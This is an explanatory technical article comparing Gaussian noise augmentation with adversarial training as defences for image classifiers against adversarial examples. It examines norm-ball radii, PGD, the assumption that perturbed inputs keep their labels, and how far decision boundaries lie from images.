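# Training on Gaussian noise as a defence against adversarial examples, and the assumption that nearby inputs share a label

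## Background: perturbed inputs, norm balls and kept labels

Gaussian augmentation means training classifiers, mostly image classifiers, on noisy copies of their training data. For each input, the trainer makes one or more copies, adds random noise from a Gaussian (normal) distribution to every pixel value, and gives each copy the original's label. The technique is standard in computer vision. Researchers also use it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that a classifier gets them wrong.

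A better-known defence, adversarial training, replaces the random noise with the most damaging small change that an attack can find. The two methods differ a great deal in the computation they need and in their effect, but both keep the original label without anyone checking what the changed input now shows. They assume that points close to an example belong to the example's class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) says that adversarial training replaces a human labeler with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

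### Classifiers, loss and labels

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Most of the evidence on noise and adversarial examples comes from two small datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255.

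Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss L(θ, x, y) over the training examples. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on input x with label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A probability of 0.9 for the right class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

A low average error doesn't protect a network against deliberately chosen inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way, and it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. When they shifted each pixel by up to 0.3 in the direction that raised the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

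That figure counts a prediction as wrong when it differs from the original digit's label, though strictly the prediction should be compared with what the changed image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make this distinction precise in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They use a labelling oracle, a function that maps any input to its true label, or to a "garbage class" if nobody could label it. In practice, the oracle is a group of people looking at pictures. An input's true label is therefore the class that careful human judges (or the real process behind the data) would give it in its current form. The kept label is the one that training or testing copies from the original.

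In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make the classifier and the oracle disagree. Researchers seldom use this definition because it requires asking people about every candidate. Tramèr and colleagues recount that the field settled instead on allowing only small changes to an input and checking whether the prediction changed.

### Two norms and the usual radii

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how its size is measured, and the two common measures behave very differently in high dimensions. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. A norm ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all points x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most ε. The ℓ2 ball is round, while the ℓ∞ ball is a box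 in which each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

Radii in different norms cannot be compared without first converting between them. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 (about 0.031) gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with a norm of 1 in both. The second perturbation is therefore smaller in ℓ2 but much larger in ℓ∞.

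The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, along with 0.3 for MNIST. Both values are still in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports results at 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a dataset of more varied photographs, and describes the choice as following recent literature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also runs its attacks at 8/255 by default.

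The original argument for such balls supports a much smaller radius than those used. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that 8-bit images discard any detail finer than 1/255, and that a classifier should not respond to a change its sensor would discard. For well-separated classes, two inputs closer than that in ℓ∞ should therefore get the same class. This supports a radius of about one grey level, and 8/255 is eight times as large. They gave a different reason for MNIST. Its pixels are close to binary, ink or no ink, so people can still read a digit after every pixel has changed by 0.25. The radius also has an upper limit because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which has no correct label.

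Not all criticism of the 8/255 convention concerns labels. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the radius unrealistically strong because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. This objection is about whether an attack would go undetected, and it doesn't imply that the label has changed, since an image that is easily detected as altered can still plainly show a frog.

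### The average and the maximum

Both defences minimise a loss over perturbed inputs, each of which keeps the label of the original example. They differ in how they combine the losses at the points around each example.

| | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for one example (x, y) | the average of L(θ, x + δ, y) | the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) |
| Perturbations δ | random draws from N(0, σ²I) | all δ with norm at most ε |
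| What training does | finds θ that minimises this loss, averaged over examples | finds θ that minimises this loss, averaged over examples |

N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value gets an independent noise draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed the left-hand objective for Gaussian augmentation in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, and the right-hand one is the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues. Both objectives use the same label y, which does not depend on δ, so both assume that a perturbed input keeps its original label.

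The maximum loss over a set of inputs is at least as large as the average loss over that set. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore interpret adversarial training as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under noise drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ box. This bound is guaranteed only if the noise stays inside the box, and Gaussian noise of the usual sizes does not. So a low worst-case loss within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 does not bound the loss that Gaussian augmentation minimises.

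Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a neural network. The average is the easy one: draw N noisy copies, take the mean of their losses, and the estimate approaches the true average as N grows. The maximum calls for a search, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it, for the ℓ∞ ball, is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here x(t) is the current perturbed image, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the norm ball by moving any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. For example, if a pixel value starts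 at grey level 120 and the radius is 8 levels, it may range from 112 to 128. If the value is now 127, the gradient is positive and the step size is 2, the step takes it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps of size 2/255 and tested with twenty. For MNIST, they took forty steps of 0.01 at radius 0.3. Each run starts from a random point near the original. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues starts at the original and takes a single step of size ε. PGD is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues offer experimental evidence instead. For each of five examples from both datasets, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They note that an isolated higher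 peak could still exist.

The same uncertainty affects testing, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Researchers therefore use several attacks to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that still receive their kept label under attack within a stated ball. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which combines Fast Adaptive Boundary, Square Attack and two self-tuning versions of PGD with different losses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this diversity, its fixed settings and its automatic convergence checks. *RobustBench* (2020), the standard public ranking of robust models, also uses it.

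### How trainers make the copies

Versions of Gaussian augmentation differ in ways that matter when comparing results. Zantedeschi and colleagues generated ten noisy copies of every training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10. They describe σ as roughly the size of an acceptable, imperceptible perturbation, which is reasonable for 0.05 but odd for 0.3, since 0.3 is close to a third of the distance from black to white.

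Others make no fixed set of copies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added fresh noise to each image every time it came up in training. They also drew σ uniformly between zero and a chosen maximum, so a model listed under "σ = 0.4" was trained mostly on weaker noise. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) samples σ in the same way. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, added noise to only half of each training batch to keep accuracy high on clean images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varies both the share of noisy images and the strength of the noise, with σ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

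The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences, includes a tool for adding Gaussian noise to training data. According to the documentation for *art.defences.preprocessor*, the tool keeps all the original samples and appends noisy copies with the same labels. At the default ratio of 1, the dataset doubles in size. The default σ is also 1, which is as wide as the entire pixel range for images scaled from 0 to 1, so users have to lower it to keep the images recognisable. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* that the method does not require labels as input because it does not change them.

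Zantedeschi and colleagues emphasised that drawing random numbers takes far less computation than crafting attacks. Seven-step PGD, for example, needs seven extra gradient computations for every batch. But Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise gave a moderate gain in protection, smaller than that from adversarial training.

### Where a noisy copy lands

In high dimensions, few noisy copies are close to the original, even though the Gaussian density is highest there. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean σ², so it is close to nσ², and the length is close to σ√n. The copies therefore lie near the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n around the original, a fact Ford and colleagues use throughout.

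CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072 dimensions, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so at σ = 0.05 a noisy copy lies about 2.8 from the original in ℓ2. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.035, so one would never see a copy at distance 2.

A noisy copy has almost no chance of landing inside the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255. A single pixel value stays within the box if its noise is smaller than 0.031, or 0.63 standard deviations, which happens about 47% of the time. The other 53% of the values, some 1,600 in each copy, move too far. All 3,072 values must stay within bounds for a copy to land inside the box, and the probability of that is around 1 in 10 to the power 1,000. The ℓ2 distances lead to the same conclusion, since the farthest corners of the box are only 1.74 from the original and the copies are 2.8 away.

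Stronger noise goes further out still. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, before any clipping.

| σ | Typical ℓ2 distance of a copy | Share of pixel values that move by more than 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 95% |

A noisy copy would have an even chance of falling inside the 8/255 box only if σ were about 0.0085, or roughly two grey levels. None of the experiments above trained with noise fixed that low. So when Gaussian augmentation improves robust accuracy at 8/255, the classifier has almost never trained on points from the region where it is tested. Any explanation of the method has to include how training at one distance affects predictions at another.

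### What "bounded" noise can mean

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it has some positive probability of exceeding any given limit. But the term "bounded noise" appears in descriptions of noise training, where it can refer to at least three different operations.

The most common adjustment is to clip the noisy image to the valid pixel range, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The *GaussianNoise* transform in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does this by default (its default σ is 0.1), and Rusak and colleagues include clipping in their training objective. Clipping hardly limits the perturbation, since a mid-grey pixel can still change by 0.5. It has the largest effect on images with many pure black and white pixels, because half the noise would push those pixels out of range and is removed. On an MNIST digit at σ = 0.3, clipping would reduce the typical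 distance between the original and noisy images from 8.4 to about 5.9.

A second option is to truncate the noise by drawing again whenever the noise on a pixel value exceeds a limit such as ε. With σ = 0.05 and a limit of 8/255, the truncated noise is almost indistinguishable from uniform noise in the box, and the typical ℓ2 distance drops from 2.8 to about 1.0. Goodfellow and colleagues used similar noise in their control experiments, drawing it uniformly between −ε and ε.

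The third operation is projection onto a norm ball, the same Π that PGD uses. In the rules given by Nicolae and colleagues, ℓ∞ projection clips every change to ±ε, and ℓ2 projection scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that. Projecting σ = 0.05 noise onto the 8/255 box leaves just over half of the pixel values exactly at the limit, and a typical distance of about 1.4. Projecting the noise to ℓ2 length 1 is practically the same as choosing σ = 0.018, because all the copies have nearly the same length to begin with. In a second method, where a small network generates the noise, Rusak and colleagues similarly rescale every perturbation to one fixed ℓ2 length, so that it lies on a sphere.

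Only truncation and ℓ∞ projection put the noisy copies inside the box that robust-accuracy tests use. The phrase "bounded Gaussian noise" doesn't specify whether the training points were 1.0 or 2.8 from the originals, and keeping the original labels may be safer at one distance than at the other.

### Two strengths of the label-consistency assumption

The label-consistency assumption holds that a perturbed input has the same true label as the original. Ford and colleagues explicitly say they will "always assume" that the correct label for a corrupted point is the one for the clean point, and they note that work on random corruptions commonly does so. This lets them define a classifier's error set, the set of points where it predicts wrongly, without having people label the noisy images. Rusak and colleagues similarly say in passing that common corruptions, including Gaussian noise, do not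 change the semantic content of an image.

But the two training objectives need different things from the assumption. Write O for the oracle of Tramèr and colleagues. Gaussian augmentation needs

O(x + δ) = O(x) for almost every random draw of δ from N(0, σ²I).

Training on Gaussian noise requires only that almost every noisy copy keep its label, because the objective is an average over copies. If one copy in a thousand has become unreadable or has turned into something else, its wrong label has a weight of one in a thousand in the loss. Label-changing perturbations that are too rare for random noise to produce during training have no effect on it.

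Adversarial training and robust accuracy need

O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ with norm at most ε.

Here a single point in the ball whose true label has changed can matter, however improbable it is under random noise, because the objective is a maximum and PGD searches for high loss. A good classifier would give the kept label a low probability at that point, so the loss there would be high. Training then penalises the correct prediction, and a robust-accuracy test records it as an error. Tramèr and colleagues identify this stronger assumption, that every point in the ball has the same true label as the original input, as the premise behind the usual definition of an adversarial example, and produce MNIST images that violate it.

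*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged and the classifier gets the perturbed input wrong. A perturbation of any size that changes the true label is therefore not adversarial. This definition is tidier, but it again requires an oracle for the true label, which norm balls were meant to replace.

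*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes an objective between the worst case and the average case. It relaxes the worst-case objective by letting the classifier fail on a small share ρ of the perturbations around each input, and a smaller ρ is stricter. The matching assumption about labels would allow the correct label to change for a share of about ρ of those perturbations.

The "every point" form implies the "almost every draw" form when both cover the same region, but not in the settings people use, because noisy copies at σ = 0.05 fall outside the 8/255 box. Even if every point in the box kept its label, those copies might not keep theirs. The reverse implication also fails, because the box could contain a point from another class even if people recognised every noisy copy ever drawn.

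## The case that training on Gaussian noise moves the decision boundary away

Gaussian augmentation trains a classifier on noisy copies that lie far from the original image, but to work as a defence it has to change the classifier's behaviour close to that image. The nearest adversarial example lies just across the decision boundary, the set of points where the classifier's two most probable classes tie. There are two main reasons to expect training on noise to push this boundary away. It penalises outputs that change steeply, and a classifier that makes few errors in noise cannot have a flat boundary close to the image.

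### Noise as a penalty on slope

For a linear model the penalty has an exact derivation. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, an output f(x) = w·x + b and the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Noise δ changes the output by w·δ, so the loss on a noisy copy is

(f(x) + w·δ − y)² = (f(x) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)(w·δ) + (w·δ)².

Now average over the noise. Every δᵢ has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. In the last term, the products δᵢδⱼ for different pixels average to zero because the draws are independent, and each δᵢ² averages to σ². This leaves

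expected loss = (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The derivation uses no approximations, so the identity holds for any σ. Statisticians call the extra term a ridge or Tikhonov penalty. It penalises slope because w is the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

A smaller slope moves the boundary because the distance from x to the boundary of a linear model is |f(x)|/‖w‖. Suppose that an object has four measurements, all equal to +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A model that uses only one measurement, with w = (1, 0, 0, 0), fits these data perfectly. So does a model that averages all four, with w = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training on clean data gives no reason to choose between them. At σ = 0.1, noise adds 0.01 to the loss of the one-measurement model but only 0.0025 to that of the averaging model, whose boundary lies at distance 2 from the data instead of 1. (Shrinking w and b together would leave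 the boundary where it was. The penalty has an effect on the boundary here because the squared loss holds the outputs near ±1.)

For a neural network, the same steps give an approximation. Expand the loss around the clean input to second order:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Averaging removes the gradient term and leaves

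expected loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Tr(H),

where Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the second derivatives along each pixel. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) gives the penalty in this form and calls it well established. It is still in use: Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, rely on it to explain why switching noise on for one pass through the data in every five makes image classifiers more robust to corruption.

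The trace measures curvature, though, and the argument needs slope. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, made the connection. For the squared loss of a network with output f, the expansion becomes

expected loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²[ ‖∇f(x)‖² + (f(x) − y) Δf(x) ],

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of the output. (Bishop prints the Δf term with an extra factor of ½ that a direct expansion does not give, but nothing depends on it.) The gradient term is the slope penalty of the linear model. The Δf term is awkward because it can be negative, so a network might lower its loss by bending its output instead of flattening it.

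Bishop showed that the term containing f(x) − y drops out at the minimum. With no noise, the best possible output at x is the average of the labels that occur there. Small noise shifts this optimum by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the labels, f(x) − y is therefore of order σ², and since the term already has a factor of σ², it contributes only at order σ⁴. This leaves the penalty σ²‖∇f(x)‖². The argument needs small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, derive the same penalty by assuming that the network fits every training point, so that f(x) − y is close to zero at each one. That assumption suits modern networks, which often fit their training data.

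Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, and Bishop treats that case too. For two classes, let p be the probability of one class and a the score behind it, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Bishop's penalty then works out as

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇a(x)‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. According to the small-noise theory, a confident classifier can therefore have a very steep score with almost no penalty.

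### Where the expansion fails

That last conclusion is wrong at realistic noise levels. If a linear classifier has a score of 10 at some image, so that p is about 0.99995, and a slope ‖∇a‖ of 100, the boundary is only 0.1 away. At σ = 0.1 the second-order formula adds 0.0023 to the loss. The true average loss over noisy copies is about 0.87, several hundred times as much, because 16% of the copies cross the boundary and the classifier is confidently wrong on some of them. The expansion uses only the slope and curvature of the loss at the clean image, where the loss is almost flat, so it leaves out the high losses beyond the boundary.

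Here the error is in the method's favour, since real noise penalises a nearby boundary much more than the theory predicts. In a deep network, the theory can also overestimate the benefit of noise. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the score is piecewise linear. Within one linear piece, the noise acts only as a penalty on the slope. But a noisy copy at distance 2.8 will usually lie in a different piece from the original, so a low loss at the copy does not guarantee a gentle slope near the original.

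The gradient term also vanishes only when the noise has mean zero at every pixel. Wiemann and colleagues show that salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, leaves a gradient term because it shifts pixels towards mid-grey on average. Clipping can also give Gaussian noise a nonzero mean. A black pixel can only get brighter after clipping, and its average change is about 0.4σ, or 0.12 at σ = 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, so the derivation does not strictly apply to clipped noise on MNIST.

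Sampling is another source of error, because the penalty is derived from the exact average over the noise, which sampling only estimates. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, argue that in high dimensions this estimate can be too loose unless the trainer makes very many noisy copies. They replaced sampling with an approximate formula for the network's average output under noise, and on small networks the result was about as robust to noise as training with 3 to 21 times as much noisy data. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) analyses a model in which the number of copies grows without limit. Noise training then becomes equivalent to training without noise, but with a different activation function and a weighted ridge penalty. This result does not rely on a Taylor expansion, but the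 model is much simpler than a deep image classifier.

Training on ordinary Gaussian noise penalises the slope of the model's output equally in every direction. Natural images are thought to lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. If the surface has k dimensions and the space has n, only about k/n of the noise's squared length runs along the surface. Jacobsen and colleagues count this as a weakness, because the noisy copies look unlike any real data, and they propose noise that stays on the surface. Their analysis shows that noise restricted to the tangent directions penalises only the slope along the surface. That would make it a weaker defence, because an attacker is free to leave the surface.

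Direct measurements of slope are scarce. Zantedeschi and colleagues averaged the length of the loss gradient over MNIST test images and got 0.0609 for an undefended network and 0.0244 after Gaussian augmentation. Single-step adversarial training gave 0.0748, so it did not flatten the loss by this measure. The theory predicts the fall with noise, but the fall is weak evidence because the gradient can also shrink when a classifier becomes more confident. When they combined the noise with an activation function that had an upper limit, the average was 0.0753, higher than with no defence.

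### From errors in noise to the distance of a flat boundary

The other argument doesn't require the noise to be small. It starts from the error rate μ, the share of noisy copies of an image x that the classifier gets wrong if each copy keeps x's label. Suppose that the decision boundary near x is a hyperplane at distance d from x, and that the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond it.

Let u be the direction from x straight towards the boundary, with length 1. A noisy copy x + δ crosses the boundary when u·δ, the part of the noise that points in this direction, is greater than d. Since u·δ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws, and the squared weights add up to 1, it is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d/σ:

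μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any μ below one half. Φ⁻¹ also appears in the guarantees for classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an input.

The number of dimensions is no longer in the formula, but it still determines how far the noisy copies are from the original. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so there is an error at distance 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the error. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of copies at distance 5.54 and still be wrong at a point 0.23 away. If the boundary is flat, the same boundary extends through both distances,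 so training on the distant copies can move it near the original too.

The argument barely depends on the noise being Gaussian. When the direction u is spread over many pixels, the central limit theorem makes u·δ close to normal for uniform noise as well. Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed that only Gaussian noise trains a model to lower its confidence gradually away from an example. They based this partly on experiments with two-dimensional toy data, which has too few coordinates for uniform noise to become close to normal in this way.

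To move the boundary further at a fixed σ, training has to reduce the error rate, and the returns diminish very quickly. At σ = 0.1 the formula gives:

| Error rate μ in noise | Distance d to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |
| 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.00 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the decision boundary. At a distance of 1, the model would misclassify about one in 10²³ noisy copies, too few to observe by sampling.

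Robustness at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is even harder to achieve. An attacker can reach a flat boundary most easily when the direction u perpendicular to it spreads over many pixels, because the attacker can change all of them at once. If u is a random direction, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary must be at least about 1.39 for the whole ℓ∞ box to stay on the correct side. This requires an error rate below 10⁻⁴³ under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

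Raising σ is more effective, because d is proportional to σ when the error rate stays fixed. A 1% error rate puts the boundary at distance 1 when σ = 0.43 and at about 1.4 when σ = 0.6. But it is hard to keep the error rate low as the noise grows. Ford and colleagues tested each of their CIFAR-10 classifiers at the noise level it was trained on, and test accuracy fell from 90.4% at σ = 0.075 to 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. The σ = 0.15 classifier got 99.9% of its noisy training images right, so it had learned to handle noise on those images, but the ability did not carry over to new ones. Even after training at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% at that noise level, and the formula puts an error within 0.31 of each of those images. A larger σ also relies more on the assumption that noisy copies keep the original's label, since a copy at σ = 0.43 is about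 24 from the original.

### How flat real boundaries are

A neural network's boundary is not a hyperplane, so the formula is useful only if the boundary is flat enough at the scale of the noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended earlier work on the relation between random and worst-case perturbations from linear classifiers to curved boundaries. In n dimensions, random noise has to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction, if the boundary curves little enough.

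Their condition for purely random directions is strict. In 3,072 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 15,000 times its distance from the image. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it might still behave as predicted. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a looser condition, which requires only that the part of the boundary near the image fit between two parallel hyperplanes. This allows the kinks that ReLU networks have.

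Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. It should be √(n/m) times as long as the smallest such perturbation in the full space, and the ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10. But even the smallest subspaces had n/100 dimensions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, and the search could choose the best direction within them, whereas Gaussian noise gives a single random direction. The result therefore supports flatness in a somewhat easier setting than the one Gaussian augmentation depends on.

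Pictures of the boundary are less conclusive because each can show only a two-dimensional slice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices near the same image in which the boundary looks flat or highly curved, depending on the directions chosen. In slices along random directions, the boundary usually lies far from the image.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error to the clean image. A flat boundary would put that error at 2.33 times σ. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Most images fell close to the predicted line. Noise training and adversarial training both increased σ and the distance to the nearest error, though noise training had more effect on σ and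 adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained model also deviated most from the line, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

This is the best evidence for the flat-boundary argument, but it has two limits. PGD searched only within an ℓ2 distance of 1, so the test does not cover images whose tolerable σ is above 0.43, where noise training would have worked best. The formula can also be far off for some images even if it agrees with PGD for most. In one ImageNet example, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any class, it found an error ("indri", a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy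 copies on the wrong side. The error more probably belonged to a small or curved region that random noise seldom enters, and training on noise gives little incentive to remove such regions.

Some failed defences provide indirect support. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only hid errors from gradient-based attacks. None of the defences improved accuracy in noise, as one would expect if moving the decision boundary farther away usually comes with fewer errors in noise.

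### The MNIST exception

The clearest exception Ford and colleagues found is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. It resists small perturbations far better than an ordinary network but is less accurate on noisy images. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. When pixels were randomly turned black with probability 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4%.

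The explanation is in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of its 32 filters were active, and that each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, which is zero until the pixel is bright enough. If the threshold is just above 0.3, no attack limited to changes of 0.3 can make the filter's output non-zero for a black pixel. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 is not limited in this way and pushes about one black pixel in six past 0.3. The threshold produces a decision boundary that closely fits the corners of the ℓ∞ box and is very different from a hyperplane.

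How much this counts against the formula depends on the norm. The formula predicts ℓ2 distance, while the network is robust in ℓ∞. Schott, Rauber and colleagues found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that the same network remains highly susceptible to ℓ2 perturbations and does little better than rounding every pixel to black or white. This roughly fits the formula, because the network makes many errors in noise and also has errors nearby in ℓ2. Those ℓ2 distances are hard to measure, however. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that the thresholds mask the gradients, so gradient-based attacks such as PGD miss nearby ℓ2 errors. Thresholding also relies on MNIST's nearly binary pixels. In CIFAR-10, where most pixels have intermediate values, it would discard information that the classifier needs.

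### What follows without a flat boundary

One result holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Let E be the set of points where the classifier is wrong, and let μ, the share of noisy copies of x that fall in E, be less than one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the form that Ford and colleagues use, states that

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

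with equality when E is everything on one side of a hyperplane. The right-hand side is the same as in the flat-boundary formula. Among all error sets with the same probability in noise, a half-space therefore keeps the typical noisy copy as far from error as possible. Any other shape brings it at least as close.

The inequality is proved only for noisy copies. It gives no bound on the distance from the clean image x to its nearest error, which can be larger or smaller than the formula predicts. Suppose that a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors, as in the earlier example, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error instead of 0.23. The noisy copies are typically only about 0.17 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit. Now suppose instead that the only errors lie in a ball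 of radius 0.01, centred 0.02 from the image. Random noise in 3,072 dimensions will practically never hit the ball, so the measured error rate is zero even though there is an adversarial example at distance 0.01.

For half of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from an error, the theorem requires an error rate in that noise below 3 in 10 million, however the classifier was trained. Ford and colleagues used PGD to measure these distances for five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The distances were already close to the theoretical limit, so changing the shape of the boundary could add little at noisy points. The researchers attribute most of the improvement from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to its lower error rate in Gaussian noise.

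## The case that training must use worst-case perturbations

If adversarial training on CIFAR-10 works mainly by lowering error rates on images with Gaussian noise, training on such images should work about as well, with much less computation. The opposing view is that a defence has to train on the attacker's perturbations, because random ones almost never point in the same direction.

This view relies on random noise usually being almost perpendicular to u, the direction from an image to its nearest error. A random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along u, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Fewer than one in ten million has even a tenth of its length along u.

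Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection in 2014 and tested it on MNIST, with an attack that could change each pixel by 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the single-step adversarial examples. A network trained on uniform noise of the same size misclassified 90.4%, and an adversarially trained one 17.9%. But noise training was unlikely to work at this radius. If a flat boundary has a random orientation, the whole ℓ∞ box of radius 0.25 stays on the correct side only when the boundary is at least 5.6 from the input, or 39 times the standard deviation of that noise. The experiment shows that noise training fails against very large perturbations, but not whether it fails against smaller ones.

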